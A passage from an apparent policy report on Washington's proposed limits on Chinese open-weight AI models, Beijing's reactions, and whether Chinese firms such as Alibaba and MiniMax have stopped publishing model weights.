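Both proposals in Congress go further. The House bill would bar agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model. The Senate text also covers models "substantially derived" from restricted ones by further training, distillation or compression, and names six of the summer's eight firms, leaving out Meituan and ByteDance. It would probably cover Thomson Reuters' model, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen, and Harvey's, which is based on Kimi K3. Zhou expects such rules to discourage some companies from using Chinese models at all, since a government supplier may not want to maintain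 a second version of its software for other customers.

By mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts American exports to the companies on it. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested that technical defences by American companies could make quick government action less necessary. Anthropic said in October that its new defences had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. In November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). This restriction affects training more than the use of finished models.

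### What Beijing has considered

China's commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and demanded its withdrawal. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), a spokesperson accused Washington of defining national security too broadly and promised "all necessary measures" but did not name any.

Chinese officials have also had doubts about open weights. On 7 July, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that officials were asking companies how to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups, according to a press list from the Hoover Institution. The motives include security and the protection of valuable technology. Tang Jie of Zhipu said in June that China would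 match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, before the end of the year.

Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought the rules might change soon. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that government support, which has helped open models a great deal, may not last. There is no sign that Beijing has imposed a general ban on publishing weights. Since the Reuters report, Moonshot and Zhipu have published the weights of new flagship models, Moonshot as recently as November.

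### Has anyone closed their weights?

Alibaba is the clearest case, since it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August but has not released those of its later Max models. It still plans to publish smaller models, so the change looks like a return to its earlier policy.

MiniMax is holding back M4's weights only until safety evaluations are finished, which is closer to Zhipu's short delay with GLM-5.3 than to Alibaba's decision.
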